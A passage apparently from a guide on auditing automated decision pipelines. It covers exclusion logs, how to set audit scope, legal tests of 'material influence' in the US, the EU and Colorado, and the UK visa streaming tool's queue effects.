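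Cobbe and colleagues ask organisations to keep information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will need it, such as a regulator, a court or the organisation's own managers. Because they don't prescribe a fixed set of records, the framework is usable in many settings, but the organisation under audit can decide what is relevant. An auditor can treat the stages as a checklist and ask why a record is missing. It may be missing because people did not realise that anyone would need it, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity".

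### Recording what a step excluded

The list of documents behind a summary omits those the software passed over, so *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) proposes recording them too. The title refers to imperial China, where the emperor made the final decision but officials controlled which papers reached him and drafted his replies. Niu sees a similar division of power when software searches, ranks and summarises files for a person who then gives final approval.

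Niu's main example is a legal research tool that searches a collection of documents and passes the best matches to a language model, which writes an answer. With each answer, the tool would store an "evidence bundle" that separately lists the material the model received, the documents that the search found but the ranking dropped, and the passages cut to fit the model's input limit. For excluded documents, the bundle needs only minimal metadata, such as the jurisdiction, year, topic and similarity score, and a standard code for the reason they were excluded, such as "redundant", "wrong jurisdiction" or "too old".

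Niu also describes a version for welfare and fraud systems. It would list the data sources and attributes that went into a case record, those the system retrieved but dropped or gave less weight, and those it cut short. At the benefits office, an entry might show that the summary tool left out the employer's letter because of its length. If entries from many cases show that the tool left out 60% of employers' letters but only 5% of bank statements, the auditor has found a pattern that would be hard to see in any single file. This doesn't require access to the inner workings of a vendor's model.

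Niu reports no trial of the proposal. The paper includes a statistical analysis of ten countries, but the analysis concerns how often AI failures become public.

The bundle has no entry for a document that the search never found, because that document was never a candidate. In an example from COSO, a marketing team used a tool to summarise competitors' product launches, and one of the tool's data feeds stopped updating. The tool kept producing summaries, but they omitted a major competitor's new product. An exclusion log would not have shown the problem. To catch such omissions, an auditor has to compare the bundle with an independent list, such as an index of everything in the claim file. Someone also has to check a sample of the reason codes against the documents, because the codes come from the system under audit.

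### Cost and privacy

Short records of exclusions need little storage. If the benefits office's summary tool finds 50 passages for each of the 3,000 reviewed claims and uses ten, it excludes 120,000 passages. At 200 bytes each, the records take up 24 megabytes. Most of the effort goes into building the log and reading it.

Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything would need vast storage and could leave reviewers with more material than they can use. COSO wants enough documentation to show what an organisation evaluated, who approved it and when it changed, but not so much that the paperwork cancels out the efficiency the software was meant to bring.

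Even a short record can reveal sensitive information. If the log shows that the tool excluded a letter from a psychiatric clinic, anyone who reads it learns that the claimant has been in contact with the clinic. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a leak could particularly harm marginalised or vulnerable people, and that police or surveillance agencies may be interested in the records. They recommend access controls, encryption and a record of who has consulted the logs.

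Singh and colleagues leave open the harder question of how long to keep the records. Deleting them early protects claimants from leaks but may destroy evidence they need for an appeal. The benefits office could keep the metadata on every claim until the appeal deadline has passed, and store full copies of the reviewer's screen only for a random sample.

### How much of the path published audits cover

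Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for AI audits that go beyond the model to its connections with data, users and other systems. They call these *system integration audits*, by analogy with checks that the aerospace industry has made since the 1960s. They searched six databases in November 2024 and added documents from their own collection. Of the 4,259 documents they screened, 58 met their criteria, and about two-thirds of those proposed a method instead of applying an existing one.

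Of the 58 documents, 88% covered data or other inputs, 67% the model and 66% its output. Only 48% covered the part of the system that users interact with, although this is where an auditor would learn what a reviewer sees. A third concerned health care, 12% hiring and 5% public services.

The documents assessed technical performance most often (69%). Some audits measured only the model but presented the result as a finding about the whole system. Only four documents (7%) assessed oversight, which the review defines as whether someone has clear authority over decisions and exercises it.

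Many organisations build a supplier's model into their own product or process. The review calls them integrators. They often could not see how the supplier had built or tested the model, so they had to judge its risks from how it behaved in their own systems. Suppliers and integrators rarely worked together to trace the whole chain, and vendors took part in only about a quarter of the audits. In one audit, at the drug company AstraZeneca, outside partners had supplied training data and models, and relying on them limited what the company and its auditors could examine.

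These figures describe the research literature better than they describe practice. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that their search of academic databases may under-represent work by industry and community groups. For example, an internal audit at a benefits agency may never be published in a journal. The search also ended two years ago, so the review offers little evidence about audits since then.

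### Working with partial access

Secrecy can make a decision impossible to trace. Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and was protected as intellectual property. An auditor can request only what the contract with the supplier allows. Cobbe and colleagues advise organisations buying a system to secure the right to audit the supplier or to compel it to provide information. COSO adds that an organisation may need its vendors to give notice of significant changes.

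Even when an office withholds nothing, an auditor may be unable to trace a decision. The office may have logged that a claim went to the review queue but not the score that sent it there. It may also have replaced the model since the decision. If it archived the old version and the original inputs, the auditor can run the claim again and check whether the score is the same. If it kept the inputs but not the old model, the auditor can learn how the office would treat the claim today, but not why it flagged the claim originally.

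The rerun has to use the original inputs. The payroll data now show that the claimant left her job, so current data would produce no mismatch flag and probably a lower score.

An auditor who cannot see the model can still count the cases before and after each step, which requires no access to software. With the office's permission, the auditor can also submit invented claims that differ in one detail and see which queue they reach. If the share of claims going to review jumps from 30% to 38% on a particular Monday, someone may have changed the model or the threshold that weekend, and emails or meeting notes from the week before may show who approved the change. A jump can also have an outside cause, such as a factory closure that brings in many unusual claims, so the auditor should check whether the claims themselves changed.

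The audit report should name the steps that the auditor could not examine. If an office did not keep the scores it used to choose people for review, the auditor can still report that the office sent 3,000 people to review and cannot show why it chose them. This supports a finding about record-keeping, but not a conclusion about whether the scores were accurate.

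## Deciding which steps the audit must cover

An auditor who traces a decision usually finds more steps than there is time to test. At the benefits office, there might be 25 steps, from the wording of the claim form to the refusal letter, while the budget covers thorough tests of four or five. A workable rule is to include a step if changing it could change whom the office considers, what the reviewer sees or which outcomes are available.

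The auditor applies the rule by imagining a change to a step and following its effects. If the automated identity check accepted a second kind of document, some of the 400 applicants it stopped would reach the claims system, so the check is in scope. If the summary tool put the employer's letter on the first screen, the reviewer would see different evidence. If his screen had a button for requesting more evidence as well as "approve" and "refuse", he would have another way to deal with a doubtful claim. The nightly database backup is out of scope because no realistic change to it would affect a claimant.

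Whether the audit must cover a step can depend on the circumstances. The order of the queue matters little if reviewers clear every flagged claim on the day it arrives, but with a six-week backlog, claimants at the bottom go without money for six weeks. The auditor therefore needs to check waiting times before deciding to leave the ranking out of the audit.

Taken literally, the rule covers almost everything, since even the colour of a button can affect how many people finish a form. The auditor can limit the work by considering only changes that the office could realistically make, and by spending less time on minor steps than on major ones. For a minor step, it may be enough to count the cases that enter and leave.

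### Putting the steps in order

The steps in scope differ in how many people they affect, how badly an error hurts those people and how easily someone can reverse it. For the benefits office, a first ranking might look like this:

| Step | People affected | Harm from an error | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity check | 400 stopped | No claim and no money | Try again later, with no refusal to appeal against |
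| 2. Score and threshold | 3,000 sent to review, 7,000 paid without it | Delay for eligible people, payments to ineligible ones | Back payment, or recovery of the money |
| 3. Summary for the reviewer | 3,000 | Refusal on incomplete evidence | Appeal with the missing document |
| 4. Order of the queue | 3,000 | A wait of up to two days | Back payment |

The identity check comes first in the audit because the people it affects lose everything and have no decision to contest, even though they are the smallest group. The queue comes last because the wait is short.

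The number of people who pass through a step can exaggerate its importance. All 10,000 claims are compared with the threshold, but raising it slightly might spare only 300 claimants a review. If the office has kept the scores, the auditor can count the claims that a realistic change would put on the other side of the threshold. The auditor also needs to check whether decisions can be reversed in practice, since a right of appeal does little for people who never use it. Cigna, for example, expected only 5% of patients to appeal its automated denials.

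A sentence of reasons for each step is easier for the office to challenge than a score calculated by rating each column from one to five and multiplying the ratings. The resulting number looks precise, but it hides the judgement that went into the ratings.

### A fair total can hide an unfair step

An auditor checking compliance also has to work out which steps the law covers. Under laws on automated decisions, this often depends on some form of *material influence*, an effect on the outcome large enough to count under the law. Older discrimination law can cover an early step without any such test.

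In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court considered an employer whose final selection numbers looked fair. The employer, the state of Connecticut, was filling permanent supervisor posts in its welfare department. Candidates first had to score at least 65 on a written test. The state then chose among those who passed, based on their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and their seniority.

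| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) |
| Won promotion | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) |

Black candidates passed the test at 68% of the rate of white candidates. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 80% as a sign of adverse impact. But Black candidates were about 1.7 times as likely as white candidates to be promoted. Four Black employees who had already been doing the job provisionally failed the test and sued. Connecticut replied that the overall result, or "bottom line", showed no discrimination.

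The court rejected that defence by five votes to four. It held that Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination, protects each person's opportunity to compete, and that promoting other Black candidates did not help those the test had eliminated. The state could still try to show that the test was related to the job.

Justice Powell argued in dissent that disparate impact is a claim about groups, so a court should look at how the whole process affects a group. He also warned that employers might abandon tests or hire by quota to avoid lawsuits, an early version of the argument against examining every step because of the burdens it creates. But an audit of Connecticut's promotions alone would have found an advantage for Black candidates and missed the only step at which they did worse.

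In 1991 Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII. A plaintiff normally has to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity, and can challenge the process as a whole only if its elements can't be separated for analysis. An auditor of hiring software therefore has a legal reason to keep results for every stage.

The federal government has largely withdrawn from enforcing this part of the law. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, decided in September 2025 to close pending charges based only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal funds. None of this repealed Title VII or overturned *Teal*, and workers can still sue.

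In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California applied these ideas to a software supplier. Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that use Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. Workday argued that it only supplies tools and that its customers decide whom to hire. In July 2024 the judge allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because its software allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others.

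In May 2025 the judge let the age-discrimination claim against Workday proceed provisionally as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had objected that each employer uses the software differently. The judge found that the applicants shared a common question, whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantages older applicants, but she did not decide the answer. The case gives auditors a reason to include the supplier's recommendation step even if a recruiter at every customer makes the final choice.

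### How heavily the final decision relies on the step

European data protection law can also apply to suppliers of scores, depending on how their customers use the score. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In the *SCHUFA* case, a German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision.

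In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have no duty to do so. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores in almost all cases.

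The ruling sets no percentage for "strongly". An auditor can start with the share of low-scoring applicants whom the bank accepts anyway, but would also have to test the reviewers' independence to tell whether they rely on the score or just agree with it. At the benefits office, reviewers pay 70% of the claims referred to them because of the score, so it would be hard to argue that their refusals draw strongly on it. The separate decision to investigate a claimant is based only on the score and the threshold. Whether the GDPR covers that decision depends on how seriously an investigation affects the claimant.

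New York City's Local Law 144 has a more mechanical test. Since July 2023, employers have needed an independent bias audit, no more than a year old, before using software that substantially assists or replaces discretionary decisions on hiring or promotion. The city's rules recognise this in three situations:

- the employer relies only on the software's output;
- the output counts for more than any other criterion;
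- the output overrules a conclusion reached by other means, including a person's judgement.

Suppose an employer weights a software score at 30% and an interview and a work sample at 35% each. The law doesn't cover the score, although the score may decide many close cases. The employer also sets the weights and has an interest in keeping the score's weight low.

The law has proved hard to enforce. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that decides its tool is out of scope does not have to publish anything.

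In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city's hotline misrouted three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about the law.

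US federal agencies apply another measure of reliance to their own systems. Under an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a *principal basis* for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact and monitor them, unless an official grants a waiver. The memorandum set an April 2026 deadline for these safeguards.

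The phrase "principal basis" allows an agency to describe an influential score as one factor among several. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), uses a model called the Hurricane Score to estimate how likely a person under its supervision is to abscond. The agency says officers consider the score alongside other information when they choose the level of supervision.

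In September 2024, more than 140 organisations asked DHS to stop using AI tools in immigration enforcement and casework if those tools did not meet the federal rules then in force, which also used the principal-basis test. Critics of the score argue that it can determine who wears an ankle monitor, whatever else is in the file. To settle this, an auditor would need to know how often officers depart from the score and what other information they see with it. The scope rule covers the model either way, because a different score changes what the officer sees.

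### Exemptions for preparatory work

The EU's AI Act starts from the task that a system performs. Its Annex III lists uses that are normally high-risk, including software that filters job applications or evaluates eligibility for essential public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system has to meet at least one of four conditions:

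- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The Act's recitals list indexing, searching and translating documents as examples of preparatory tasks. At the benefits office, a program that files the claimant's 14 documents by date would probably qualify. The summary tool is harder to classify. Its supplier could call it preparatory, but a summary that leaves out the employer's letter may change the outcome.

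A system can't qualify for the exemption if it *profiles* people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability, behaviour or economic situation. A model that estimates how likely a claimant is to commit fraud does this, so the office couldn't claim the exemption for it by arguing that the score only prepares a reviewer's work.

The supplier makes the first assessment, and if it considers a listed system exempt, it must document why. An auditor can ask for this document and compare it with how the office uses the tool. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on the classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed the date. The obligations for Annex III systems do not start until December 2027.

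### Colorado's "non-de minimis" test

Colorado has gone further than most places in writing a law that covers steps before the final decision. Its *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to automated decision-making technology that *materially influences* a consequential decision in fields including employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. The bill replaced a 2024 AI law that never took effect.

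The definition requires the software's output to be a "non-de minimis" factor, meaning more than a trivial one, and to affect the outcome. Under the Act, an output can affect the outcome by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying, or by otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

A company must tell people before it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the tool's role within 30 days and, on request, offer a human review to the extent commercially reasonable. It must also keep, for at least three years after the decision, the records needed to show compliance, which may include version identifiers and logs of changes.

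The Act doesn't apply to a tool that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review of administrative processing. It also excludes low-stakes or routine decisions, such as administrative routing, customer service triage and workflow management, but only if they do not materially influence eligibility, selection, pricing or access. A program that sends each file to whichever clerk is free would be exempt, but one that assigns files by a score that affects who gets a loan would not, even if it is called "routing". The auditor therefore has to establish a step's effect before deciding whether this exception applies.

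The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* includes an example of how early in a process the Act can apply. Software selects 10 of 87 applicants for interviews, and the employer has to inform the other 77. In another example, a bank uses software to decide which overdue credit card debts go to collections, and the draft treats that referral as a decision that requires a notice.

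The invented benefits office would probably fall outside the Act for two reasons. The Act excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, and the department said in October that the law does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). An auditor who used the statute to set the scope would leave out the fraud model that selects claimants for review. The law sets the minimum scope for a compliance audit, but an auditor with a wider question can cover more.

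### The presumption and what became of it

The Act does not say how small a factor must be to count as de minimis. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), also from August, offered two definitions for comment. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental"; it is not enough that other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, any factor that is not substantial can be de minimis, for example because independent information played a significantly larger role. If a software score counts for 20% of a hiring decision and interviews for 80%, an employer would have little chance of avoiding the Act under Standard 1 but a reasonable chance under Standard 2. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) also judged that Standard 2 would make it easier for companies to argue that the Act does not apply to them.

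Both versions came with the same presumption. The state would presume material influence if an output constrained a set of options, set a threshold, or produced a rank, score, recommendation or other inference, provided that three conditions held:

- the output concerned the person whom the decision was about;
- the decision-maker reviewed it, or someone used it to screen the information that the decision-maker received;
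- it was consistent with the outcome.

This wording covers much of what happens before a final decision. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips observed in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that it fits most screening tools in applicant-tracking systems. Standard 1 left a gap, though, because a company could cite as evidence against the presumption that the decision-maker never saw the output. A manager who receives ten names may never see the scores that eliminated the other 77 applicants.

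The interim draft of 6 October kept the presumption, including the wording on options and thresholds, and adopted Standard 2's approach to de minimis factors. According to Mondaq, it also added two considerations that an auditor can check: whether staff have internal instructions to treat the output as authoritative, and whether the software processes data that the decision-maker could not reasonably review or replicate.

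The department adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text, under which the state presumes material influence if the company using the tool looks at an output about a person, such as a score or a rank, before or while deciding. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes a wider reach in *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026). On the firm's reading, an output may also count if someone uses it to filter, organise or narrow the information considered, or to decide without meaningful human involvement. That reading would cover the 77 applicants.

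Neither account mentions the August wording on constraining options and setting thresholds. The Act's definition still includes outputs that constrain a decision, so a tool that narrows the options can fall under the law with or without the presumption.

In a hiring example from the adopted rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The state presumes that the score had a material influence because the manager saw it, but the employer can probably rebut this presumption with evidence of the manager's own review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else. To rebut it, the employer can show, for example, that the manager independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the manager decided against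 the AI's output also helps.

Human review therefore has a different effect in Colorado than in California, whose rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026) that California's rules cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool is outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado has no such general exception. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner points out in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) that an output usually matters to the decision, or there would be no reason to use the tool.

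The AI company xAI has challenged the Act in federal court, and a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's motion. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file that motion, which puts the deadline at 17 December, and that it may choose not to file. The rules become final 20 days after publication, according to National Law Review (2026).

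The Act is still due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 companies will generally have 60 days to fix an alleged violation before facing penalties. An auditor can already use the Act's definitions as criteria, but there are no enforcement decisions yet to show how the state applies them.

### Is the test too broad?

Business groups objected to the Act's breadth from the start. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argued in July that the "non-de minimis" threshold is much lower than California's and could discourage innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) warned that the Act could cover a very broad range of ordinary business activity.

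By October the Chamber had a more specific complaint. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) supported Standard 2 but argued that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may agree with the software because both are right. If agreement triggers the presumption, an accurate tool falls under the law more often than an inaccurate one, and companies have less reason to pay for human review.

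A recruiter and a program can agree often even if neither influences the other. Suppose each rejects 80 of the same 100 applicants without knowing the other's choices, and the choices are statistically unrelated. They will agree on about 68 applicants, with 64 rejections (80% × 80%) and four acceptances (20% × 20%). Agreement in 68% of cases would then be no evidence of influence.

However, the presumption only decides who has to produce evidence. The employer knows what the recruiter read and for how long, but a rejected applicant cannot find out. If the applicant had to produce the evidence, the law would be almost impossible to use. In the October draft, a company could already escape by showing an independent review. The presumption is most burdensome for companies that do careful reviews but keep no record.

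Crenshaw also asked the department to exclude tools that apply fixed human rules, such as eligibility thresholds, because the tools exercise no discretion of their own. This exclusion is reasonable for a law about the judgements of software, but it would be a poor basis for an audit, because people exercise discretion when they write the rules. Cigna's list of accepted diagnosis codes is a fixed rule, and an audit that ignores fixed rules will not examine the choice of which codes to accept.

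The objection about cost is harder to answer. Crenshaw complained that the department had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs, and without one it is difficult to judge whether the benefits justify the paperwork for a small firm. The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay instead urged the department to strengthen the rules, and EPIC testified at the October hearing.

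An auditor faces the same trade-off on a smaller scale, but has more freedom than a legislature, which must set one rule for every company. The auditor can spend half a day on a step that may not need covering, then decide whether to examine it further.

### Two sample scope statements

Whatever the auditor decides, the report should state it where readers will see it. For a final-point audit of the benefits office, the statement could read:

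> This audit covers the 900 claims that reviewers refused between 1 January and 30 June 2026. The auditors reworked a random sample of 100 refusals and checked whether each outcome was correct, whether the reviewer had authority to refuse the claim and whether the file was complete. They did not examine how the office chose claims for review, the 7,000 claims it paid without review, the 2,100 it paid after review or the forms that never became claims.

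If the auditors find eight wrong refusals, a reader can conclude that roughly 4% to 15% of the 900 were wrong, or about 40 to 130 people. The reader can also rely on the report's findings on authority and paperwork, within similar margins. The statement does not show that the office reviewed the right claims, treated groups of claimants equally or paid only eligible people. A press release saying "independent audit finds benefits system fair" would be false, even if the auditors had found no errors.

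An upstream audit needs a longer statement, because it has to name the versions and settings that the auditors tested:

> This audit covers the 10,400 forms that applicants submitted between 1 January and 30 June 2026. The auditors counted the cases entering and leaving each step. They tested the identity check, matching rule 12, risk model 4.2, the review threshold of 0.65 and summary tool 2.0. They reworked random samples of 100 stopped forms, 400 claims paid without review, 100 paid after review and 100 refusals. They did not test the order of the review queue, because reviewers handled every claim within two days. The supplier did not give them access to the model's training data. The audit does not cover people who never submitted a form.

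From this statement and the results, a reader can learn how many people each step set aside and how often the office was wrong about them, including people no reviewer saw. The statement also gives the reason for leaving out the queue, so the reader can judge that decision. The results apply to model 4.2 with a threshold of 0.65. If the office installs version 4.3 in July, the reader will need a new test before assuming that the results hold for it.

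## Reviewing how cases are routed

Routing can affect an applicant even when nobody intends it to influence the outcome. In one queue, an application may get six minutes from a junior member of staff. In another, it may get 18 minutes from a senior one, a phone call to the employer and a three-week wait. To review routing, an auditor lists the queues and compares how staff treat the cases in each. The auditor then checks a sample of cases for routing errors and looks for ways staff bypass the system. If the organisation allows it, the auditor also sends a random subset of cases to a different queue to see whether the outcomes change.

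### Listing and comparing the queues

The list should include every place where a case can wait or stop, whatever staff call it. The benefits office has two official queues, payment and review, but the 400 forms that the identity check stopped are in effect a third queue.

Britain's visa centres had a less obvious queue of applications that staff had marked "complex", for instance while they verified a document. Marking an application this way removed it from the figures on how quickly the centre decided cases. Bolt (2017), in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, examined 88 applications that the Croydon centre had put in one such category in January 2017. Bolt, then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found that 33 did not belong there, including some that were waiting only because of computer problems.

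The same inspection covered the *streaming tool*, which UK Visas and Immigration, the part of the Home Office that decides visa applications, had been introducing since 2015. The tool put each application through a series of yes/no questions, based partly on data about past immigration abuse. It then rated the application green, amber or red, for low, medium or high risk. An officer saw the rating and decided whether to grant the visa. For a visit visa in Croydon, the ratings had these consequences:

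| | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions expected per officer per day | 75 | 35 | 25 |
| Time per decision in a 7.5-hour day | 6 minutes | 13 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Extra checks, such as calls to employers | Not because of the rating | Yes | Yes |
| Decision that a manager had to check because of the rating | Refusal | Neither | Grant |
| Copies of documents to keep after a grant | None | Relevant ones | Relevant ones |
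| Applications, January–February 2017 | 13,560 | 3,662 | 6,421 |
| Refused | 3.64% | 18.92% | 51.41% |

The queues also differed in staffing. UK Visas and Immigration trained some junior staff to decide the lowest-risk applications, and gave them less training than full officers on parts of the work. Istanbul had a "super green" rating for such cases, with a benchmark of 100 decisions a day. In late 2016, Istanbul officers averaged 137 decisions a day, or just over three minutes each, although managers said borrowed staff and longer days might explain part of the figure.

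Unequal treatment can be justified, since a regular visitor with a steady job may need less scrutiny than someone whose bank statements look forged. But the auditor can still compare the queues to find where errors are most likely to go unnoticed. In Croydon that was the green queue, where officers had the least time and kept no copies of the evidence when they granted a visa.

Officers' notes did not make up for the missing documents. Of 40 notes on granted visit visas in Croydon, 25 were incomplete or generic. Inspectors found 13 notes with much the same pasted paragraph, including the words "Streamed Green. Risk assessment – Low". The Home Office replied that a low-risk grant needed less detail. But someone reading such a note later would learn the rating and little about why the officer agreed with it. A similar paragraph on an amber application recorded an extra check that nobody had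 carried out.

### Why checking only departures favours agreement

Officers had to involve a manager only when they went against the rating, by refusing a green application or granting a red one. They had dozens of decisions to make each day, so an officer in doubt had a practical reason to follow the rating. The Home Office's IPIC tool creates a similar imbalance, because officials have to give an explanation only when they reject a recommendation.

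The managers' check could also only bring outcomes into line with the rating. A manager could overturn the refusal of a green application or the grant of a red one. The check could not correct an officer who had wrongly followed the rating, because no manager had to review that decision.

In the two months in the table, Croydon officers departed from the rating in about 3,600 decisions (494 green refusals and 3,120 red grants). They followed it in about 13,070 green grants and 3,300 red refusals. If 2% of those green grants and 10% of those red refusals were wrong, officers would have granted about 260 visas in error and wrongly refused about 330 people. The check on departures would have caught none of these mistakes.

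General quality assurance was supposed to cover the rest through random samples. But Croydon had five managers in post instead of the agreed eight, and they told inspectors they had been unable to do any sampling.

Bolt worried about *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. An officer who sees "green" may read a bank statement less critically than one who sees "red". He warned that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool", especially for green applications. Managers told his inspectors that the rating was only an indicator of risk. But when the inspectors later disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify those decisions.

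However, officers granted almost half of the red applications, so they clearly did not treat the rating as an instruction. Managers also rarely overturned their decisions. *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020) reports that, across all visa types in Croydon, managers overturned about 2% of the decisions they reviewed in 2015, 2016 and 2018, and 11% in 2017. If these figures hold for decisions that departed from the rating, managers usually let those decisions stand, and the pressure to agree came mostly from the trouble of asking. The figures may also be low because the reviews were superficial. In the 2017 inspection, Bolt found that most reviews in his sample used a template and that many missed errors.

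### Why the refusal gap cannot show bias

Croydon officers refused red applications 14 times as often as green ones. The tool may have predicted well, and officers may have been right to refuse the half of red applicants who failed to meet the rules. Or the two groups may have been equally eligible, and officers who saw a red rating may have looked for reasons to refuse. Or the extra time and checks may have uncovered problems in red applications that officers would have found in green ones had they looked as hard.

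A little algebra shows what is missing. Let *g* be the share of green applications that officers refused and *r* the share of red ones. Let *x* be the share of red applications that officers would have refused if they had handled them as green, with the same label, time and checks. Then:

*r* − *g* = (*r* − *x*) + (*x* − *g*)

The term *r* − *x* is the effect of the queue, and *x* − *g* is the difference between the applications themselves, as it would appear under the quicker green treatment. In Croydon, *r* − *g* was about 48 percentage points. If *x* was 45%, the queue accounted for only 6 of those points, and if *x* was 10%, it accounted for 41. The refusal statistics are the same in both cases, and *x* can't be calculated from them because nobody handled the red applications as green.

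### Re-routing a random subset

An auditor can estimate *x* with an experiment. The auditor picks half of the red applications at random and has officers handle them as green. Because the choice is random, the two halves are equally eligible on average, so the difference in their refusal rates estimates the effect of the queue. With 500 applications in each half and refusal rates of 51% and 40%, the estimated effect would be 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six.

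The same test on green applications needs a larger sample because refusals are rare. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 3.6% to 6%, the auditor would need about 1,200 applications in each half.

This design measures the combined effect of the label, the time and the checks. To isolate the label's effect, the auditor can add a group of red applications that get the red queue's time and checks but reach officers without the label. If officers refuse 51% of those as well, the label made no difference.

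An effect of the queue isn't always an error. If checks in the red queue uncover forged documents, the higher refusal rate is right, and the quicker treatment lets forgeries through. Someone who hasn't seen the ratings should therefore make new decisions on a sample of cases from each group, with enough time and evidence to get them right.

The experiment affects real applicants. Low-risk people moved to a slow queue wait longer, and high-risk people moved to a fast one may get visas they should not have. The auditor can reduce the first problem by moving few cases and putting them at the front of the slow queue. For the second, a different officer can make a trial decision that does not affect the applicant, although people may decide less carefully when nothing depends on the decision.

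DWP's random control group for benefit advances allows a similar comparison. Since the employees see no risk rating, a higher rate of confirmed fraud among the cases the model selects is more likely to come from good prediction than from a label making employees suspicious.

### The end of the streaming tool

By the time of Bolt's 2020 report, the tool was a database that assigned points for nationality, the past year's data on immigration abuse by similar applicants, occupation, age, travel history and other factors. His inspectors judged its influence from interviews, observation and grant rates. They were confident that officers did not refuse red applications automatically, but less sure that officers considered every green one on its merits. Staff said in August 2019 that Croydon was granting 99.5% of green applications and 55% of red ones among African applicants for visit visas.

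The Home Office's instructions were in tension on this point. One note warned against setting expected grant rates for each rating because this might lead to unconscious bias. Another, which explained why managers had to approve green refusals, said that green cases "should normally fall to be issued".

Bolt recommended that the Home Office explain the tool publicly and set up an auditable system for reviewing all three ratings, so that green grants and red refusals would also be checked regularly. In February, the Home Office (2020) accepted the recommendation and discussed what it could publish about the tool and about nationality, but its reply did not mention the review system.

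Six months later the Home Office withdrew the tool. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a digital rights group, had brought a legal challenge, arguing that the tool discriminated by race and contained feedback loops. According to the council, as reported by DIGIT, biased enforcement and visa statistics kept certain countries on a list of suspect nationalities, and their citizens were then more likely to be refused a visa. The withdrawal was part of the Home Office's response to the case, so no court ruled on these arguments.

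Such a loop would make the refusal gap even harder to interpret. If high ratings lead officers to refuse more people, and those refusals then count as evidence of risk, the ratings will seem more accurate each year even if the applicants have not changed.

### How inspectors audited the replacement

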